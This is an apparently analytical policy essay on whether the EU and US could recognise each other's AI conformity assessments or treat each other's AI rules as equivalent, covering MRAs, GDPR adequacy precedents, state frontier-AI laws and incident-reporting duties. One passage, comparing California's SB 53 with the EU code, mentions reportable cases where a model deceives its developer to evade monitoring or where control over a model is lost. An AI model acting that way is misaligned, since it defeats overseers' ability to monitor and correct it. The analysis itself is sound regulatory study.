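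By October 2026 the only harmonised standard was the one on quality management. Unless the others are ready before the rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, the Virginia company will need an outside assessment. An agreement under Article 39 would let an American body do it. That body would still apply the AI Act, but the company could work with assessors nearby and might avoid a queue for European ones.

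This benefit may not last, because once the full set of standards exists, the company can follow them and assess the system itself. The standards would also make it easier for European officials to trust an American assessor, so recognition may become practical around the time fewer companies need it. Recognition also wouldn't help with sales to police, immigration or asylum authorities, because in those cases a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body.

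Nor would an MRA help OpenAI or Anthropic with their duties as model developers, since general-purpose models don't need a certificate.

### AI inside a medical device

Recognition could do more for AI in regulated products. Suppose a Boston company makes software that looks for tumours in chest scans. EU medical device law generally requires a notified body to assess such software, and Article 43 of the AI Act adds that Act's requirements to the assessment. From August 2028, the company will need a notified body that can assess the software under both laws.

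An agreement limited to the AI Act would be of little use to the Boston company, because it would still have to go to a European notified body under the device rules. The negotiators would also need to cover medical devices, one of the sectors in which the 1998 agreement stalled.

The United States has more to offer on medical devices than on stand-alone AI. The FDA reviews many devices before sale, including software that uses AI, so European manufacturers would benefit if it accepted more assessments from European bodies. Medical devices may therefore be a better place to start mutual recognition than recruitment or biometrics, despite the bad precedent.

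### What the EU would get in return

For most stand-alone AI, American assessors and providers would get most of the benefit from mutual recognition unless Congress creates a federal certification requirement. A European company doesn't need a federal AI certificate to sell recruitment software in Ohio, for example, so there is no such certificate that the United States could authorize European bodies to issue.

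The electrical safety annex had the same problem with the roles reversed. American companies had little to gain, nobody in the United States pressed OSHA to cooperate, and it did not cooperate. State AI laws probably can't fill the gap either. Nicolaidis and Shaffer found that extending the 1998 approach to services regulated mostly by individual states had proved impossible.

The EU might still agree in return for something else, such as lower tariffs. More assessors could also shorten the wait for European providers. Both are reasons to negotiate, but the 1998 agreement was also a package, and regulators still held back in sectors where they saw risks for themselves and no benefit.

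### The August 2025 joint statement

Recognition returned to the transatlantic agenda as part of a tariff deal. Two paragraphs of the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) deal with different kinds of recognition.

In paragraph 8, the two sides "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars. This is mutual recognition of rules, so a car built to American standards could in principle enter the EU without meeting European ones. In the same paragraph, they also promise to "facilitate conformity assessments to cover additional industrial sectors". That sounds like recognition of certificates, but the paragraph doesn't name the sectors or set a date.

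In paragraph 13, on mutual recognition of conformity assessment, the EU reaffirms that American bodies can become notified bodies for all the essential requirements of its Radio Equipment Directive, including cybersecurity. This builds on the 1998 telecoms annex. NIST updated its checklist for the cybersecurity requirements in September 2025. The two sides also promise, indirectly, that they "will commit to negotiate" a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity.

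The statement mentions AI only in connection with the EU's intention to buy at least $40 billion worth of chips from the United States. It doesn't mention the assessment of AI systems. The phrase "additional industrial sectors" could, on a generous reading, include them, though it fits machinery better than recruitment software.

The EU acted on the tariff commitments first. The European Parliament approved the deal by 440 votes to 151 in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*). Later that month, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that the Council had adopted two regulations to carry out the tariff commitments.

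The cybersecurity MRA was much less advanced. In May 2026 DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for digital industries, said there was an "urgent need to start working on" it. A month later, its *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026) proposed starting with radio equipment, where American bodies already have a way to assess products for the EU market. It is unclear whether formal talks have begun since.

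Time is short for that pilot, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act replaces the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment on 11 December 2027. Negotiators could spend a year agreeing on how to test against requirements that are about to be replaced. DIGITALEUROPE argues that the pilot would still show where the two sides' requirements differ. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, since legislators have already amended the AI Act once and most of its high-risk rules do not yet apply.

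### Does recognition lower protection?

Critics of MRAs worry that lenient foreign assessors will let in unsafe products. Defenders usually reply that assessors still apply the importing side's rules, so the level of protection stays the same. This reply is mostly convincing for radios. If the rules set a limit on interference and a method for measuring it, competent laboratories in California and Sweden should get nearly the same result, and officials can retest a radio if they doubt the certificate.

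The reply is much weaker for the Virginia company's stadium system. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. Suppose the system wrongly flags one visitor in 10,000, or about five people in a crowd of 50,000. One assessor might consider that appropriate. Another might ask how the company chose its test photographs, whether the error rate rises in poor light, and whether most of the five are likely to be black. Both assessors could be competent and honest and still disagree about whether the system complies.

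When European authorities accept an American assessor's certificate, they also accept an American judgement about what the European rule requires. Formally, this is recognition of conformity assessment, but in practice it comes close to recognition of rules. Companies would also have a reason to look for the most lenient assessor.

Notified bodies inside the EU can disagree in the same way, and companies can shop around among them too. But European courts and authorities can eventually settle what "appropriate" means for all of them. The safeguards of the 1998 agreement would help less, because a side that challenges a laboratory has to give objective reasons to doubt the laboratory's competence or compliance. That is hard when experts haven't agreed on what a competent test looks like.

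An AI agreement could deal with some of this through a trial period in which European and American bodies assess the same systems and compare their results. The 1998 agreement provided for similar confidence-building periods. But until shared test methods exist, the EU would have good reason to limit recognition to narrow tasks, such as checking a quality management system against the published standard.

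## Equivalence: counting compliance with one law as compliance with another

Under a mutual recognition agreement, an American laboratory would test an AI system against European rules. An equivalence decision would let the developer follow American rules instead. The EU would first have to judge whether American law protects people about as well as its own. It has made that judgement about the United States three times, in data protection.

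### Three decisions on American data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU. Under Article 45, the Commission may decide that another country, or a territory or sector within it, protects personal data adequately, and companies can then send data there without further safeguards. The Commission drafts the decision, the EU's data protection authorities give an opinion, and the member states vote. The Commission must review the decision at least every four years and can amend, suspend or repeal it if protection gets worse.

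The first decision on the United States, known as Safe Harbour, dates from 2000. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, complained about Facebook's transfers after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, and in 2015 the Court of Justice struck the decision down. The Court held that "adequate" means "essentially equivalent". Another country may protect people by different means, but they must work in practice. The Commission therefore compares outcomes more than texts, including whether a European can get a remedy.

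In 2020 the Court also struck down the second decision, Privacy Shield. It found that American surveillance programmes went beyond what EU law considers strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson who handled Europeans' complaints could not bind the intelligence agencies. More than 5,000 American companies had joined the scheme, and the Court gave them no transition period.

The third decision, the Data Privacy Framework of July 2023, relies on an executive order that limits surveillance and on a new review court. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 against a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. But the judges assessed the situation as it stood in 2023, so they did not decide whether later changes in Washington had weakened the safeguards. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025.

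The United States had no general federal privacy law when the Commission made any of these decisions, so the lack of a federal AI law would not by itself rule out equivalence. American companies join the Data Privacy Framework voluntarily, by certifying to the Department of Commerce that they follow its principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that breaks its promise. The European Commission accepted this voluntary scheme because an American agency could enforce it.

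Financial regulators use equivalence more routinely. In 2016 the Commission accepted American rules for certain derivatives clearing houses, provided the clearing houses met particular margin requirements. These decisions can end for reasons that have little to do with the rules. In 2019 the Commission let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a wider treaty with Switzerland.

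### What the AI Act accepts

The AI Act has no counterpart to Article 45 of the GDPR. Article 2 applies the Act to any provider that places a system or model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and no other article lets compliance with a foreign AI law count instead. Article 39 covers only who may assess a system's compliance with the Act. Article 2 exempts some foreign public authorities that use AI in law-enforcement cooperation with the EU, provided their country offers adequate safeguards for fundamental rights, but this exemption does not cover companies selling software.

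EU legislators used equivalence between EU laws. Under Article 17 of the AI Act, a bank that follows EU financial rules on internal governance has met most of its duty to run a quality management system for AI, but following American banking rules does not count toward that duty.

The Commission therefore could not declare American AI rules equivalent on its own authority. Parliament and the Council would first have to amend the Act, or the EU would have to conclude an international agreement that takes precedence over it. TBT Article 2.7 only obliges the EU to consider accepting foreign technical regulations.

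### What the code of practice gives an American developer

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may resemble a form of equivalence, because American companies helped to shape it and many have signed it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the code was finalised on 10 July 2025 and covers transparency, copyright and safety. By August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

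Developers that sign the code can use it to show how they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code, which should mean fewer requests for information, and it must take their commitments into account when setting fines. But the code gives no presumption of compliance, and signatories that break the Act can still be fined. The code is a European document that explains a European law, so following it does not involve any recognition of American rules.

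Meta's position is closer to equivalence. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It could submit the safety framework it wrote for California, and the Commission might find much of it satisfactory. But the Commission would still be judging that one company's measures against the AI Act, and the next developer would have to make its own case.

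### The clauses in three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have written equivalence into their frontier AI laws, which cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Illinois calls its clause "interoperability", as does the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, but in trade-law terms it is equivalence.

The three clauses work in much the same way. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer then declares to the agency that it intends to follow the federal standard. From then on, meeting that standard satisfies the corresponding state duty, and failing to meet it violates state law.

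| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Must it designate a standard? | No, it may | No, it may | Yes, if one qualifies |
| What the federal standard must cover | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits |
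| State deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

A guidance document can qualify, which matters because much federal AI policy is voluntary. Suppose NIST published guidance on reporting AI incidents that matched California's requirements. A developer could ignore it without breaking federal law. But if California designated the guidance and the developer chose to follow it, California could penalise the developer for departing from it.

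The Illinois clause is broader than the other two and harder to satisfy. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the federal standard has to meet every condition. A federal rule that dealt only with incident reports could replace the California and New York duties, but it would not replace any Illinois duties because it would not require audits. If a standard qualified, a developer could rely on it for the whole Act "to the extent" that it met the federal requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* interprets this as covering only the corresponding state requirements, which seems the safer reading.

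None of the statutes defines "substantially equivalent", so state officials have a lot of discretion. California and New York must revoke a designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions, while Illinois has to update the guidance on its website. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also requires developers that report to federal authorities to send the state copies of their reports at the same time.

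So far, no standards have qualified under these clauses. When Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, Forkast reported that no qualifying federal standards existed, and the law firm Thompson Coburn noted that the clause works only "if federal policy catches up".

EU rules cannot qualify in any of the three states, however strict they are, because all three clauses cover only federal documents. A state's legislature would have to amend its clause first.

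### The Illinois bill that named the AI Act

A rival bill in Illinois, SB 3444, would have given EU rules legal effect. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not have been liable for critical harms, such as the death of 100 people, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could have met those conditions by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules for general-purpose models, which the bill identified by citing Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

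OpenAI backed SB 3444 and had already signed the EU code. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was supporting a different bill, and that experts thought SB 3444 unlikely to pass because it required so little of developers. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*). Five days later, the House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Capitol News Illinois reported that OpenAI supported that bill too.

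SB 3444 shows that a state can refer to EU requirements in a single line, but also that equivalence can lower protection. The developer only had to *agree* to be bound by the European requirements, and the bill did not specify what would happen if the developer then broke them. Signing the code brings supervision by the AI Office in Europe, whereas in Illinois it would have protected the developer from lawsuits.

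### Safe harbours for the NIST framework

Some states give legal weight to voluntary frameworks instead. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or "another nationally or internationally recognized" risk management framework. This wording is more open than the frontier laws' clauses and could cover the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and conceivably a European standard.

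Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as originally passed, offered a similar defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while otherwise following a recognised framework such as the AI RMF. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect and kept debating changes, so a company should check the current text before relying on the defence.

For the Ohio company that sells software for ranking job applicants, these provisions are more useful than the frontier laws, which don't apply to it. They could help it defend itself against a state attorney general, but they would not help with its French customers.

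### One incident, two reports

Incident reporting is a good test of equivalence because both sides already require it of the largest developers. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice adds deadlines. California's requirement is in the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. The legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces the reporting section.

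| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious cybersecurity breaches | Catastrophic harm; stolen model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury; certain kinds of deception by a model |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger |
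| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act | $1 million per violation |

If a developer loses control of a model and someone dies, both reporting duties apply. The EU deadline for a death is 10 days after the developer learns that its model was involved, so a report finished by then would normally be in time for California as well. California's report needs only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU report also has to cover the chain of events and the developer's response, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. One document could therefore serve for both, with a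 line or two added for California. The developer would still have to file it twice, because neither authority accepts a report sent to the other. It would also have to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if people were still in danger.

Other incidents fall under only one of the two regimes. If thieves copy a model's weights but nobody is hurt, the developer must tell the AI Office within five days but does not have to tell California. This difference follows from late amendments to SB 53, which limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A chatbot that contributes to one person's suicide could also trigger a European report without meeting California's definition of a reportable incident.

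California's reporting rule is broader than the European one when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. It requires a report even if no harm follows. The European definition mostly depends on harm, so the same behaviour might not be reportable unless it involved a cybersecurity breach.

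If California's clause did allow foreign rules, its officials would find it hard to decide whether the EU's qualify. The European deadlines are generally as short as California's or shorter, but the European triggers leave out something that the state's legislators chose to include. The decision would be easier in New York and Illinois, where the EU requirements would probably fail on timing alone, because a report that arrives on the tenth day is a week late under those states' 72-hour rules.

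The penalties differ far more. For a company with Microsoft's 2025 revenue of $281.7 billion, a fine of 3 per cent would be about $8.5 billion, more than 8,000 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. The fines would not need to match exactly for an equivalence decision, but the Commission would have to consider whether $1 million would deter a company that size.

### Is there anything in Washington to recognise?

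On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a pact that Duball describes as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess those controls, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

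The EU could not treat this pact as it treated the Data Privacy Framework, which is also voluntary but has detailed principles, a public list of participants and a role for the FTC. The FTC can act against deceptive business claims generally, so it might act against a company that advertised an audit that never took place, but it would be much harder to prove that the company's controls were not "robust".

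Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits from January 2028, with conflict-of-interest rules, published findings and fines. The state law therefore gives the EU much more to assess on audits than the national pact does. The pact probably wouldn't qualify under Illinois' equivalence clause, which calls for a federal document that *requires* audits.

The US government also reviews some advanced models before release. Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) reported that companies can give officials access for up to 30 days under a voluntary framework that the White House does not plan to publish. The reviews may be rigorous, but the Commission could hardly declare unpublished rules equivalent.

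Congress could change this, but none of the federal bills proposed in autumn 2026 had become law by early December, and the Commission cannot recognise a bill until it is in force. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 asked Congress to override state AI laws, although the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026) points out that five of its seven pillars call for new federal action, on subjects such as child safety and fraud. A federal statute that replaced the state laws with lighter duties could leave the EU with less to recognise than it has now.

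The EU could in theory recognise the state laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that together they pull American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. This holds only for safety frameworks and incident reports. The state laws start at 10^26 operations, while the AI Act's stricter duties generally start at 10^25, so the state laws don't cover a model between the two thresholds. The three laws also don't replace the Act's requirements on copyright and training data or its rules for high-risk systems. Courts may also strike down some of the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that New York's law could withstand a constitutional challenge more easily than California's because it is limited to models with a connection to the state.

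### Who wants recognition, and why

American critics of the AI Act mostly object to its cost. Nagrath (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that American firms will bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs because they supply most of the powerful models and many of the high-risk systems used in Europe. Fines depend on worldwide turnover, even when AI brings in a small part of it. Nagrath estimates that the regulated business accounts for less than 5 per cent of Microsoft's revenue.

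Nagrath's point about who pays is sound. The argument about fines is weaker, because European companies face the same formula and the 7 per cent maximum that Nagrath cites applies to prohibited practices, not to the duties of model developers. Nagrath wants the EU to simplify its rules and work more closely with Washington. Equivalence would cut costs only for companies that had comparable American rules to follow, and without those rules it would amount to an exemption from the EU's.

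Some in the industry would prefer less regulation on both sides. According to Axios, Elon Musk complained at the G20 innovation summit in September 2026 that new things in the EU are "generally default illegal". Someone who holds that view has little reason to want a strict American law that the EU could recognise as equivalent.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told Axios that American safeguards often come through court cases but address "very similar concerns", and that the contrast is not "so like black and white". Her view fits the approach used in adequacy decisions, which are based on a law's effects rather than its form. But a lawsuit usually follows an injury, and the judgment binds the parties to that case, whereas the AI Act requires a provider to assess its system before anyone gets hurt. Similar concerns justify comparing the two systems, but they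 don't show that people would be equally safe under either.

Opponents of recognition fear that it would indirectly let in weaker rules. Critics of the September pact give this fear some support. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Europeans who relied on American rules would also have no vote if Congress or a state later weakened those rules.

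Defenders of equivalence can reply that the EU grants it unilaterally and can withdraw it. The data-protection cases show that this safeguard works, but slowly. The Court struck down Safe Harbour after 15 years and Privacy Shield after four. In both cases the Commission had kept its decision in force, and the Court ruled only after a private citizen complained.
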